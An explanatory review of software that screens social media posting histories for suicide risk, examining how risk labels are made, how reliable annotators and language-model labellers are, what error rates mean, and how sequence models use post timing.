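# Screening social media posting histories for suicide risk: reliability, the cost of errors and safeguards

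## What is being screened for, and what would count as success?

Suicide risk screening on social media uses software to identify, from their posts, people who may be thinking of ending their lives. Researchers in computer science and psychology have worked on it for more than a decade, mostly with posts from Reddit, Twitter (now X), Facebook, Instagram and the Chinese platform Weibo. Many early systems judged single posts. A growing number now analyse one person's dated posts in chronological order and assign a level of risk. The hope is to reach people whose risk no doctor, helpline or relative knows about.

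Mara, an invented user, complains in her first post that she has slept badly since losing her job. Sixteen days later she writes that she has stopped answering her friends, and eleven days after that she calls herself a burden on her family. Nine days later she writes that she wishes she could stop existing. Two days after that, well after midnight, she writes that she has been thinking about suicide and asks whether anyone else has felt this way.

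*Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for sequences like this one. The system takes five consecutive posts and the number of days between them, and outputs a probability for each of four risk levels, from lowest to highest: Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. For Mara, the most likely level might be Ideation. A platform could turn that result into a flag, an output that sends her post to a reviewer or triggers a response.

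Yang and colleagues count the answer as right if it matches the label on the user's sixth post, which they treat as the user's current risk state. Suppose Mara's sixth post thanks the strangers who replied, and it gets the label Indicator. "Ideation" then counts as a mistake, even if she feels exactly as she did the night before. If she dies without posting again, these five posts never enter the data as a sequence, because there is no sixth post.

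### Language, state and event

The term "suicide risk detection" is used for three different tasks. The easiest to set up is recognising suicidal language. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this task in the private Instagram conversations of people aged 13 to 21, where talk of self-harm ranges from the casual to the critical. Wording alone can mislead, because the same sentence may express real distress or ordinary exasperation, as noted in *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Detecting suicide risk can also be confused with content moderation. A moderator may want to know whether a post could harm its readers, and *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) stresses that this is a separate question from whether its author is in danger.

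Checking whether a system has judged a person's present state correctly requires evidence from outside the post. Someone has to interview the person or give them a questionnaire, then compare the answers with the system's output. Many people at risk never use explicitly suicidal language, so a system can classify every post correctly and still be wrong about the person who wrote them.

Studies that forecast risk differ in the event they forecast. In 2020 *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* introduced SAIPH, a model that scores Twitter users over time. It forecasts suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, rather than suicide attempts. When a user's score peaked above a threshold set for that individual, the odds of ideation in the following ten days were about seven times as high. Li and colleagues forecast the risk level of a user's next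 post, which again describes the user's language.

### Ideation, plan, attempt and death

Serious thoughts of suicide are far more common than attempts, and attempts are far more common than deaths. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, estimates that 13.9 million American adults (5.3%) had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million attempted suicide. The shares were higher among adolescents aged 12 to 17, of whom 10.3% reported serious thoughts and 2.9% an attempt. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* gives 48,824 suicide deaths across all ages for 2024, a year when an estimated 14.3 million adults seriously thought about suicide, or roughly one death for every 290 adults with such thoughts.

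Most people with suicidal ideation do not go on to plan or attempt suicide. In older US survey data, *Mental health treatment use and perceived treatment need among suicide planners* found that 69.8% of adults with ideation had neither made a plan nor attempted suicide, while 11.9% had made an attempt. Among those with a plan, 34.2% had made an attempt. Not everyone moves from ideation to a plan to an attempt in that order. In a German sample of adolescents and young adults, *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults* found that 24% of those who had attempted suicide reported no ideation or plan, though that figure is based on eight people. How often a person had suicidal thoughts was not associated with acting on them.

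Surveys of this kind look back over a person's past, but recording ideation first and then following people over time tests prediction better. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies that allow this test, covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Only 41% of those who died had expressed ideation when assessed earlier. Of the people who expressed ideation, 0.3% of those from outside psychiatric care and 3.9% of psychiatric patients went on to die by suicide.

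The share of deaths with earlier ideation ranges from 0 to 97% across individual studies, so the pooled numbers are rough. They also come mostly from what people told clinicians, often at a single assessment. People may post thoughts they would never tell a doctor, and software that follows their posts for months could detect thoughts that began after the appointment. But even a system that identified present ideation perfectly would predict death poorly, since nearly everyone it flagged would live. The better reason to look for ideation is that it signals serious distress, which McHugh and colleagues think always calls for careful assessment.

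### Posts, users and sequences

A system can assess Mara's writing in more than one way. A post-level system scores her fifth post without using the other four, as most moderation software does. A user-level system assigns a label to Mara herself, based on many posts. A sequence model analyses her posts in order, along with the time between them, and can in principle detect that she is writing more often and more bleakly.

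A label on a person has to apply to a particular time, though, and studies handle this differently. In *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality*, Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021) compared pooling a user's whole history into one judgment with working through it post by post. With pooling, Mara's posts from her worst night still affect the judgment long after she has recovered. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, Tao and Zhou, 2025), a collection of 14,613 Reddit posts by 1,265 users, gives each user the level of their latest post, so one calm message would put Mara at the bottom of the scale.

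Suicide risk changes quickly. Li and colleagues followed 237 Reddit users who had each posted at least seven times within a week, and describe risk levels that rise and fall from one post to the next. They also note that the period of greatest danger often lasts only minutes or hours. The average gap between posts in their data was two and a half days, so a crisis can begin and end between two posts, even among people who post unusually often.

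### From a clinical interview to four levels

Most of these label schemes descend from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, which clinicians use in interviews. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) describes four parts. The first rates the severity of ideation in five steps:

1. a wish to be dead
2. active but unspecific thoughts of suicide
3. thoughts that include a method
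4. some intent to act
5. intent with a plan

Another part rates how intense the thoughts are, such as how often they come and how well the person can control them. A third records behaviour, including preparations for an attempt and attempts that the person or someone else stopped. The last rates the medical damage from any actual attempt.

The scale's designers deliberately separated ideation from behaviour, which earlier work had placed on a single continuum. In a treatment study of 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide, they also found that those whose thoughts had included intent, which falls in the upper steps of the ideation scale, were more likely to make another attempt during the study. These patients were already at very high risk, so the result may not apply to the general public.

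Gaur and colleagues found that the clinical categories did not fit Reddit as they stood. A person who describes past suicidal thoughts in order to comfort a stranger would count as having ideation. They therefore worked with two extra categories, one for supportive users and one called Indicator. Later schemes mostly drop the supportive category and keep four levels, which Zheng and colleagues define roughly as follows:

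- Indicator: nothing suggests that the writer is suicidal. The post may be about somebody else, or the writer may deny any intent.
- Ideation: the writer has thoughts of suicide, passive or active, but mentions no action.
- Behavior: the writer mentions preparing for an attempt, or self-harm without a clear intent to die.
- Attempt: the writer mentions a past attempt, whether or not any suicidal thoughts remain.

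These levels differ from the interview in several ways. They put ideation and behaviour back on a single scale. A passive wish to die and an active intention can share a level, although intent was what distinguished the adolescents at higher risk. An interviewer can ask about a plan and be told there is none, whereas someone whose post doesn't mention a plan may still have one. Under this definition, a person who survived an attempt ten years ago and is now well gets the highest level if she writes about it, though other schemes define the levels differently.

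Even so, the case for levels is that different people need different responses. Krishnan and colleagues match each level to what a clinician would do. Indicator calls for no individual response beyond making sure that resources are available. Ideation calls for a direct conversation, a safety plan and a follow-up appointment, Behavior calls for prompt evaluation, and Attempt calls for emergency care. They argue that with only a yes-or-no flag, a platform must either treat every disclosure as an emergency or respond too weakly to the few that are.

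### Counting the errors

The basic measures of error all come from one small table. In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies, including one by Vongtangton and Goebert of 142 Instagram users recruited in Hawaii. Thirty-three of the users reported current suicidal ideation in a survey. Vongtangton and Goebert then tested how well a model could find those 33 from their text, images and account details. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the review.

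| | Reported ideation | Did not report ideation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 100 | 116 |
| Total | 33 | 109 | 142 |

The 16 people with ideation whom the model did not flag are false negatives, or missed cases. The nine people without ideation whom it flagged are false positives, or false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the system flags, here 17 of 33, or 52%. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, here 100 of 109, or 92%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here 17 of 26, or 65%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group with the condition, here 33 of 142, or 23%.

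A reviewer who opens a flagged account mostly cares about PPV, while Mara's sister would care about sensitivity. Improving one usually worsens the other. An earlier Instagram study in the same review, with 52 participants, had a sensitivity of 84% but a specificity of only 56%. Its model correctly flagged 21 of the 25 people who were acutely suicidal and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 27. The researchers tested the model on the same people they had used to build it, which inflates the result. PPV also depends on prevalence, and falls as the condition becomes rarer even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the Hawaii study, nearly one in four participants had current ideation, a much higher rate than a platform would find among its users as a whole.

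All these figures are for self-reported current ideation. Every number would change if the first column were headed "died by suicide within ten years" instead. McHugh and colleagues' sensitivity of 41% and PPV of 0.3% are for a table of that kind, with expressed ideation as the flag.

### The case for screening, and what success would mean

The argument for screening starts with the many suicidal people who receive no care. According to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026), only 50.3% of American adults with serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 received any mental health treatment that year. The share was 42.6% among men and 26.1% among people without health insurance. Existing prevention programmes mostly rely on people to seek help, and *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) argues that many suicidal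 people have little motivation to do so. Some of them do post on social media. Reddit's forum for people with suicidal thoughts, r/SuicideWatch, receives about 42,000 posts a month, according to Gaur and colleagues, who consider it unrealistic to ask clinicians to read their patients' posts on top of their existing work.

The argument has gaps. A treatment survey can't show how many of the untreated half write about their thoughts online. Men go without treatment more often and die by suicide at much higher rates, yet women generally outnumber men in the studies reviewed by García-Martínez and colleagues that recorded gender. Finding people also removes only some of the obstacles to care. SAMHSA asked people who felt they needed mental health treatment but had not received it why they had gone without. Of these, 44.9% said they did not know how or where to get it, and a well-aimed message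 could help with that. But 61.4% thought it would cost too much, and 72.9% thought they should have been able to cope alone.

Success would mean that screening helps people who would otherwise have been missed, without unacceptable harm to everyone else whose posts the system scans. This is much harder to achieve than a good score on labelled posts. As an illustration, if half of the 17 people whom the model in Hawaii correctly flagged were already in treatment, as in the national survey, screening would bring eight or nine new people to the attention of someone who could help. If an offer of support made a real difference to one in three of those, about three people would benefit.

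Those three people have to be weighed against nine false alarms and 142 people whose accounts software has searched for signs of suicidal thinking. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to the flag. A message with a helpline number does little harm, while a wellness check, in which police or other responders come to the door, can frighten someone who was never in danger and expose private matters to family or neighbours. The 16 missed people are mostly no worse off than they would have been without the system, unless someone close to them had come to rely on it. To find out whether the gain is real, researchers would have to compare people who were screened with similar people who were not, and track who got help and who came to harm in each group.

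## Where do the risk labels come from, and how reliable are they?

Most researchers who build screening systems never find out whether the people in their data were suicidal. They train and test their models on labels that a person, a rule or another model has attached to the posts, so the reported accuracy measures how well the new model reproduces those labels. He, He and Liu (2026), in *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, reviewed 136 journal articles from 2021 to 2025, 38 of them about suicide or self-harm. In 104 of the articles, the labels were based on which forum a user had posted in, which keywords or hashtags they had used, or how they described themselves. Another 19 combined automatic labelling with human checks. Seven used questionnaires and six used clinical or administrative records, so fewer than one study in ten had evidence about the person from outside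 the posts.

These counts cover all mental health topics together. The review by He and colleagues also excluded conference papers, and computer scientists introduced some of the best-known suicide datasets at conferences and workshops, so the counts probably understate the role of human annotators in suicide research.

### Labels from forums and keywords

The method that takes the least work is to label each post by the forum it came from. For *Suicide And Depression Detection*, a dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle, the user nikhileswarkomati collected every post made to r/SuicideWatch between December 2008 and January 2021 and labelled them all "suicide". The "non-suicide" posts come from r/teenagers. *Suicidal Ideation Detection Reddit Dataset* (Mafi and Alam, 2023) also takes its suicidal texts from r/SuicideWatch. Because nobody has to read the posts to label them this way, the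 Kaggle collection could grow to more than 200,000 posts.

People who read posts from r/SuicideWatch often disagree with that label. Annotators of RSD-15K, a collection by Zheng and colleagues, placed 4,615 of its 14,613 posts (32%) in the Indicator category, meaning that nothing suggested the writer was suicidal. The forum also welcomes people who are worried about somebody else. Conversely, a suicidal teenager who posts in r/teenagers is labelled safe. Mara's first post, about sleeping badly since she lost her job, would be labelled suicidal or not depending on which forum she chose. A model can also score well on such data by learning how the two forums differ in topic and in the age of their users, which has little to do with risk.

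Keyword searches can also bring in irrelevant posts and miss relevant ones. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) spent 14 days collecting 8,346 posts from the social network Bluesky that matched a list of suicide-related terms. Many were jokes, or were about news, fiction or other people. Further labelling can remove those posts but can't recover posts by people whose wording was not on the list. Because those posts never enter the data, nobody can count them as missed cases.

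### Language models as annotators

Chhetri and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, to sort the posts that matched. It received one post at a time, without the user's history, and returned 1 for suicidal ideation or 0 for none. This is a form of weak supervision, in which researchers accept labels they know contain errors because they take little effort to produce. The model labelled 26% of the posts as suicidal.

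Two annotators with a background in computing and no clinical training then labelled 276 of the posts independently and settled their disagreements together. They judged 65 posts to be suicidal. The model had found 36 of these, a sensitivity of 55%, and had wrongly labelled only two of the other 211 as suicidal. The sample somewhat understates the model's sensitivity, because posts the model had labelled suicidal made up a smaller share of the sample than of the full collection. If the posts the model had labelled suicidal and those it had not were each sampled at random, weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives a sensitivity of about 73%, which would still leave roughly 750 suicidal posts in the full collection with the wrong label.

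When the task was to recognise any disclosure of mental distress, the same model, Llama-3-8B, flagged too many posts instead. In a second sample of 250 posts, it found 42 of the 43 disclosures that the annotators accepted, but it also labelled 110 other posts as disclosures. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a language model will flag too many posts or too few without testing it on the task at hand. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of a newer model.

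A classifier trained on labels that miss cases learns to miss the same kinds of post. This does not lower its test score, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Chhetri and colleagues therefore describe their cross-validation scores as a measure of consistency with the labelling model.

Voting is one way to reduce such errors. To get more training data, Yang and colleagues collected about 5,000 further sequences from r/SuicideWatch and had several language models label each one under the same written guidelines. The risk level with the most votes became the label, and 3,722 sequences remained after filtering. Voting removes mistakes made by only one model, but it is much less effective against mistakes that the models share. Models that have learned from similar text and follow the same guidelines probably share many.

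### Crowdworkers and specialists on the same users

The University of Maryland's Reddit dataset offers a rare chance to compare cheap human labels with expensive ones. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, asked annotators to read a user's posts on r/SuicideWatch in order, up to five at a time, and to choose one of four levels:

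- None: no evidence that the person is at risk of suicide.
- Low: some factors could suggest risk, but the annotator doubts that there is much.
- Moderate: there could be a genuine risk of an attempt.
- Severe: the annotator believes the person is at high risk of an attempt in the near future.

Annotators had detailed instructions on what to look for: thoughts (including the sense of being a burden), feelings such as hopelessness or agitation, practical matters such as access to lethal means, and context such as earlier attempts or isolation. They were never to lower a rating because the user sounded better in a later post.

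Papers give different sizes for this dataset because they count different stages of its construction. Shing and colleagues started with 11,129 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch and had at least ten posts across Reddit. They drew 1,097 of them at random for labelling, but the crowdworkers lost interest after 934. Dropping every batch of posts with fewer than three ratings left 865 users. Four specialists also rated 245 of these. Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019), in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, count 621 remaining users, whose data were used in a competition among 15 research teams. Lao, Lane and Suominen (2022), in *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media*, add 245 and 621 to get 866, one more than in the original paper, which makes no practical difference.

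The version that researchers can now apply for also contains 11,129 control users who had not posted on r/SuicideWatch, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* page. No annotator rated the controls, so even this carefully labelled dataset relies on forum membership to define its comparison group.

The specialists were a suicide prevention coordinator for US veterans, a co-chair of a standards committee for the national suicide helpline, a doctoral student trained in suicide assessment and a clinician in emergency psychiatry. Shing and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average across pairs of specialists was 0.81, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8 for reliable labels. Among crowdworkers it was 0.55, even though they needed a good record and had to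 agree with the researchers on seven clear test cases before they could start.

Two of the specialists had the detailed instructions, and their agreement score was 0.84. The other two had only the definitions of the levels and their own training, and their score was 0.77. Shing and colleagues attribute the difference to the detailed instructions, but with only two people in each group, it could just as well be due to differences between the individuals.

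The table compares the specialists' consensus with the crowd's on the 245 users whom both groups rated.

| Specialists' consensus | Crowd: None | Crowd: Low | Crowd: Moderate | Crowd: Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| Low | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 | 50 |
| Moderate | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 | 115 |
| Severe | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 | 44 |
| Total | 47 | 26 | 76 | 96 | 245 |

The crowd rated 84 users higher than the specialists did and 38 lower. It rated 96 users Severe, and the specialists agreed on only 34 of them. Shing and colleagues consider overrating risk the better kind of error when a human will review the flags. That holds as long as reviewers have time to check nearly three users rated Severe for every one a specialist would rate Severe.

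Part of the gap may come from how the specialists' votes were merged. Shing and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the most likely true label from several imperfect ratings. It put 78 users at Severe when applied to the two specialists with detailed instructions and 78 when applied to the other two, with 61 users in both groups. Yet the consensus of all four has only 44 users at Severe. The crowd's 96 is much closer to 78 than to 44, so how much the crowd appears to overstate risk depends on which specialists' votes are counted.

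These choices affect models' scores. Zirikly and colleagues expected the specialists' ratings to be more accurate, but used crowd labels for both training and testing in the competition. They wanted the training and test labels to match, and new crowd labels would be easier to get for later rounds. In the crowd-labelled data, 258 of 621 users (42%) are rated Severe, compared with 18% of the users the specialists rated. A team could win by imitating the crowd's judgment, including its tendency to give high ratings.

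The 245 users in the table show roughly how much that would matter. Shing and colleagues treated the crowd's labels as predictions of the specialists' consensus and calculated a macro F1 of 0.50. Macro F1 combines sensitivity and PPV and counts every risk level equally. A model that reproduced the crowd's labels for these users perfectly would therefore also score 0.50 against the specialists.

### How much agreement is that?

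The same table can yield quite different measures of agreement. The specialists and the crowd chose the same level for 29 + 13 + 47 + 34 = 123 of the 245 users, or 50.2%. Some of those matches would happen by luck. To estimate how many, multiply the share of users whom the specialists put at a level by the share whom the crowd put there, and add up the results for the four levels. For None this is 36/245 × 47/245, or about 0.028, and the total over all four is 0.266. Plain kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

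kappa = (0.502 − 0.266) / (1 − 0.266) = 0.32

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a user whom the specialists call Moderate and the crowd calls Severe counts the same as one whom they call None and Severe. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance. In the table, 102 users are one level apart and cost 1 point each, 14 are two levels apart and cost 4, and six are three levels apart and cost 9. That adds up to 212 points. If the two sets of ratings had the same totals but no connection with each other, the expected cost would be about 533. Therefore:

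QWK = 1 − 212/533 = 0.60

Both numbers are correct. QWK penalizes small disagreements only lightly, and most of the disagreements are small. This suits a system that only has to put people in a rough order for review. But the largest group of disagreements is the 51 people whom the specialists rated Moderate and the crowd rated Severe. QWK barely penalizes that one-step difference, which matters a great deal if a Severe label sends responders to someone's door and a Moderate label sends a message.

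Published agreement coefficients are hard to compare because they treat near misses between risk levels differently. Fleiss' kappa, a common choice when there are more than two annotators, counts a near miss as a full disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated to count it as either a partial or a full disagreement. All of these measures also depend on how common each risk level is in the sample.

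### Smaller teams with more training

Other researchers have used a few trained annotators or experts instead of a crowd. The main Reddit datasets with ordered risk levels are the following.

| Dataset | Size | What gets a label | Levels | Annotators | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, specialist part | 245 users | The user, by the highest level found | None, Low, Moderate, Severe | Four specialists in suicide risk | Alpha 0.81 |
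| Maryland, crowd part (CLPsych 2019) | 621 users | The user, by the highest level found | None, Low, Moderate, Severe | At least three crowdworkers per batch of posts | Alpha 0.55 |
| Reddit C-SSRS | 500 users, 15,755 posts | The user; in a later version also each post, for 448 users | Supportive, Indicator, Ideation, Behavior, Attempt | Four psychiatrists | Alpha 0.79 in pairs, 0.69 as a group |
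| RSD-15K | 1,265 users, 14,613 posts | Each post; the user takes the level of the latest one | Indicator, Ideation, Behavior, Attempt | Three trained annotators | Fleiss' kappa 0.72 |
| Protective Factor-Aware | 237 users, 2,515 posts | Each post | Indicator, Ideation, Behavior, Attempt | Three trained researchers | Fleiss' kappa 0.84 |

For RSD-15K, Zheng and colleagues trained their annotators on 100 expert-labelled posts until each annotator reached 95% accuracy. Anyone who was unsure about a post had to leave it for a joint decision at the end of the day. Experts also checked a tenth of each day's work. But only 4,384 of the posts were labelled by all three annotators, and the kappa of 0.72 comes from these. A single annotator labelled each of the other 10,229, with a daily quota of 500 posts, which allows less than a minute per post over an eight-hour day.

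The Protective Factor-Aware set has the highest kappa in the table and the narrowest selection of people. Li and colleagues began with 6,943 users of r/SuicideWatch and kept only the 237 who posted often enough, or about 3%. Of these users' posts, 31% are labelled Behavior or Attempt, meaning that they describe preparations, self-harm or past attempts, against 20% in RSD-15K. The researchers also labelled 19 risk factors and five protective factors, such as social support and ways of coping, with a kappa of 0.79. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose the set for the competition described in *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*, in which teams must predict each user's risk level and point to the evidence for it. Because the 237 users must be divided between training and testing, how teams do on a few people at the rarest level could decide the ranking.

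Psychiatrists cost more, so the sets they rate stay small: 500 users in the Reddit C-SSRS data and 516 posts in a later benchmark. Even they found some categories hard. When Gaur and colleagues extended their labels from users to individual posts, they dropped the 52 users in the Indicator category because the psychiatrists disagreed about them too much, so some papers describe the dataset as having 500 users and others 448. For the remaining posts, they report an agreement of 0.88, which is the figure for the two psychiatrists who agreed most. Agreement across the six pairs ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, and agreement among all four psychiatrists was 0.76.

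Removing those 52 users made the remaining labels more consistent. But many people on such forums write about divorce, illness or bereavement without mentioning suicidal thoughts of their own, and a working system would have to assess them too.

### Schemes that contradict each other

Datasets can use the same names for risk levels but define them differently. The next table applies three sets of definitions to four invented writers. For the Maryland scheme, it shows the ratings an annotator would probably give, because that scheme relies on the annotator's overall judgment.

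| The writer | Shing and colleagues (Maryland) | Zheng and colleagues (RSD-15K) | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions an attempt many years ago and is well now | None or Low | Attempt | Attempt |
| is making preparations for an attempt | Severe | Behavior | Behavior |
| intends to make an attempt soon but mentions no preparations | Severe | Ideation | Attempt |
| describes a job loss and poor sleep, with no mention of suicide | None or Low | Indicator | Indicator |

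The Maryland levels are ordered by how likely an attempt seems in the near future, and a past attempt is one consideration among many. The four levels of RSD-15K, which the IEEE BigData competitions also use, mix history with present danger, so someone who recovered from an attempt years ago ranks above someone who is preparing for one tonight. A past attempt is a serious risk factor and a good reason to ask how someone is doing, but it isn't more urgent than a present plan.

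If a platform used the RSD-15K definitions with the responses that Krishnan and colleagues propose for each level, the woman who recovered years ago would get emergency care and the person making preparations would get the slower response. A model trained to treat the four levels as steps on one scale of danger would also learn to rate the recovered woman as being in the greatest danger.

Zheng and colleagues would place the third writer, who has a firm intention but shows no sign of preparation, at their second-lowest level, while Yang and colleagues would place the same writer at their highest, even though the two schemes use the same names for their levels. The meaning of "indicator" also varies. Zheng and colleagues use it for no sign of risk, Yang and colleagues for the expression of warning signs, and Gaur and colleagues for people who have known risk factors but no apparent wish to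 harm themselves.

The schemes also differ in how they treat changes in risk over time. Under the Maryland rule against lowering a rating, Mara keeps the level of her worst night even after she recovers, whereas RSD-15K labels her by her latest post. Both labels would be correct under their own rules. A model trained on one dataset and tested on the other would lose marks for following the rule it was trained on, so a poor result may reflect the different definitions as much as the model.

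### Agreement and truth

High agreement shows that different people can apply a set of rules in the same way, but not that the rules identify those in danger. If the three annotators of RSD-15K had applied their rules perfectly, their kappa would be 1, and the woman who recovered years ago would still have the highest label. Training annotators until they match an answer key, settling doubtful posts together and dropping a category that causes disagreement can all raise agreement without making the labels reflect the writers' actual state more accurately.

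Annotators can also agree and still be wrong, because they all read the same posts and know nothing else about the writer. If someone hides a plan behind cheerful messages, four psychiatrists can all miss it. Zirikly and colleagues acknowledge that they have no information about later attempts or deaths. They see their competition as establishing, at minimum, face validity, which means that the predictions look sensible to informed readers.

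The agreement among the Maryland specialists is still evidence that the posts contain something trained people recognise. The specialists came from different institutions, and two of them worked without the detailed instructions, yet they mostly assigned the same posts the same level of risk. Low agreement is easier to interpret, because if crowdworkers often disagree about the level, many of their labels must be wrong whatever standard is used.

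Asking account holders about their suicide risk can identify people whose posts show no sign of it, such as someone who is suicidal but writes only about football. In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues used 83,292 posts by 1,002 Facebook users for whom they also had clinically valid psychological measures. Labels based on such measures can also be used to test models trained on other labels, although few studies have done this.

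Self-reports also have weaknesses. People have to agree to take part, which keeps samples small and may leave out the most withdrawn. They may hide suicidal thoughts when answering a questionnaire, as they would with a doctor. Their answers describe one moment, while their posts may span years, so researchers have to decide which posts the answers apply to. Clinical records, the source of labels in six of the 136 studies that He and colleagues reviewed, can include attempts and diagnoses that no post mentions. But they leave out people who have not reached a health service, and the main argument for screening is about those people.

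## How do models use the text, order and timing of posts, and does history help?

Once posts have labels, researchers can train a model to estimate a user's risk level from everything that user has written so far. Earlier posts can help clarify one that is short or ambiguous. Mara's third post, in which she calls herself a burden on her family, is more worrying if she has also stopped answering her friends. In most tests, though, including a user's history has improved the estimates only slightly or not at all, and few researchers have checked whether using the order and timing of posts improves on using the text alone.

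### One model, step by step

The model that Yang and colleagues built for sequences like Mara's is typical of recent designs. It first uses MentalRoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters trained on Reddit posts about mental health, to turn each of the five posts into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. MentalRoBERTa splits a post into up to 512 tokens (words and parts of words) and processes them together to produce a single vector. Posts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, but no single number stands for hopelessness or isolation. Yang and colleagues left half of MentalRoBERTa's layers unchanged and adjusted the rest to their task, which saves computing time and preserves more of its earlier training.

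The model then encodes the time since the previous post. Mara's gaps are 0, 16, 11, 9 and 2 days, where the first is 0 by convention. Any gap longer than a year counts as 365 days. A small network turns each gap into a second list of 768 numbers:

time vector = ReLU(LayerNorm(W × gap + b))

W and b are lists of 768 numbers that the model learns in training. LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard average and spread, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model adds this time vector to the post's vector, so the numbers for Mara's fifth post reflect both its text and the two-day gap since her fourth.

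For long gaps, W × gap is much larger than b, so a still longer gap mainly multiplies all the numbers by the same factor, which LayerNorm's rescaling cancels out. Unless b becomes very large in training, gaps of 100 and 300 days therefore get almost the same time vector, while gaps of zero and two days can get quite different ones.

Three Transformer layers then relate the posts to one another. In each layer, the model compares every post's vector with all five and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. Each post's new vector mixes information from all five in those proportions. The vector for Mara's third post can therefore include information from her second, about no longer answering friends.

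Next, attention pooling combines the five vectors into one summary. The model compares each vector with a learned "query" vector and gives more weight to those that match it better. If the weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, half of the summary would come from Mara's latest post. The model can also add statistics on the length and spacing of the posts. Two output layers (the "dual heads") then turn the summary into probabilities, and the model averages their results. One of these layers accounts for the order of the risk levels.

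In the published equations, only the time gaps mark the order of the posts. A Transformer treats its inputs as an unordered set unless something marks their positions, so if Mara's second and fourth posts changed places and each kept its gap, the equations would give the same forecast. The software may include a position marker that the description leaves out.

The model predicts the label of the sixth post, not a clinical event. It doesn't receive the date of that post, which might come an hour or a year after the fifth.

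### Other ways to use a posting history

Early systems mostly counted words. Li and colleagues describe one from 2018 that counted parts of speech and words from psychological word lists in tweets, then passed the counts to simple classifiers such as logistic regression. Counting words discards their order, and if researchers join all of a user's posts before counting, they lose the order of the posts too.

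Recurrent networks use the order of posts by processing them one at a time and updating a running summary after each one. The most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), also learns how much of the old summary to keep at each step. A plain LSTM receives no information about timing, so five posts in one afternoon and the same five posts over a year produce the same output. Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues (2025) note in *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* that most models of users' timelines have had this limitation, and they describe newer designs that build the time between posts into the network.

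Other researchers use a long history but ignore its order. In *Leveraging Psychiatric Scale for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) used a 15-item scale that nurses use to assess suicide risk, with items such as hopelessness, alcohol and drug use, and a family history of suicide. They wrote 20 example sentences for each item. Their system finds the posts most similar to each item, scores the item and combines the 15 scores into a risk level. A post from two years ago can count as much as one from yesterday. That is reasonable for family history, which doesn't change, but much less so for a suicide plan.

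At the other extreme, *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) assigns one of the same four levels to a single post. Such a system can't detect that someone is getting worse, but it can assess a person's first post.

The model that Li and colleagues published in 2025 pays particular attention to protective factors, such as a way of coping or a sense of responsibility to others. A language model turns each post into a vector, and an LSTM runs through the sequence in both directions. The model then multiplies each post's vector by a number that depends on the time between posts:

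time factor = σ(θ − μ × gap)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the model learns θ and μ. If θ were 2 and μ were 0.2, a gap of two days would give a factor of 0.83 and a gap of 16 days a factor of 0.23. These factors affect how much weight each post gets in the summary the model uses to predict the next post's level.

The same model learns to recognise risk and protective factors in each post, and gives each group a share of influence, with the two shares adding up to 1. Training raises the protective share when a user's risk level falls at the next post, and the risk share when it rises. In one published example, a user's level fell and the protective share was 0.58. Li and colleagues hope that these shares will help clinicians understand what drives a change. But the training rule attributes every fall to protective factors, whatever the cause. If Mara's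 next post is calmer because she has changed the subject, the rule still attributes the fall to a coping strategy she mentioned earlier.

Their data offer limited support for individual protective factors. Of 24 risk and protective factors, five differed significantly between posts followed by a high risk level and posts followed by a low one. Coping was the only protective factor among the five, and social support made almost no difference. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one factor would appear significant by chance.

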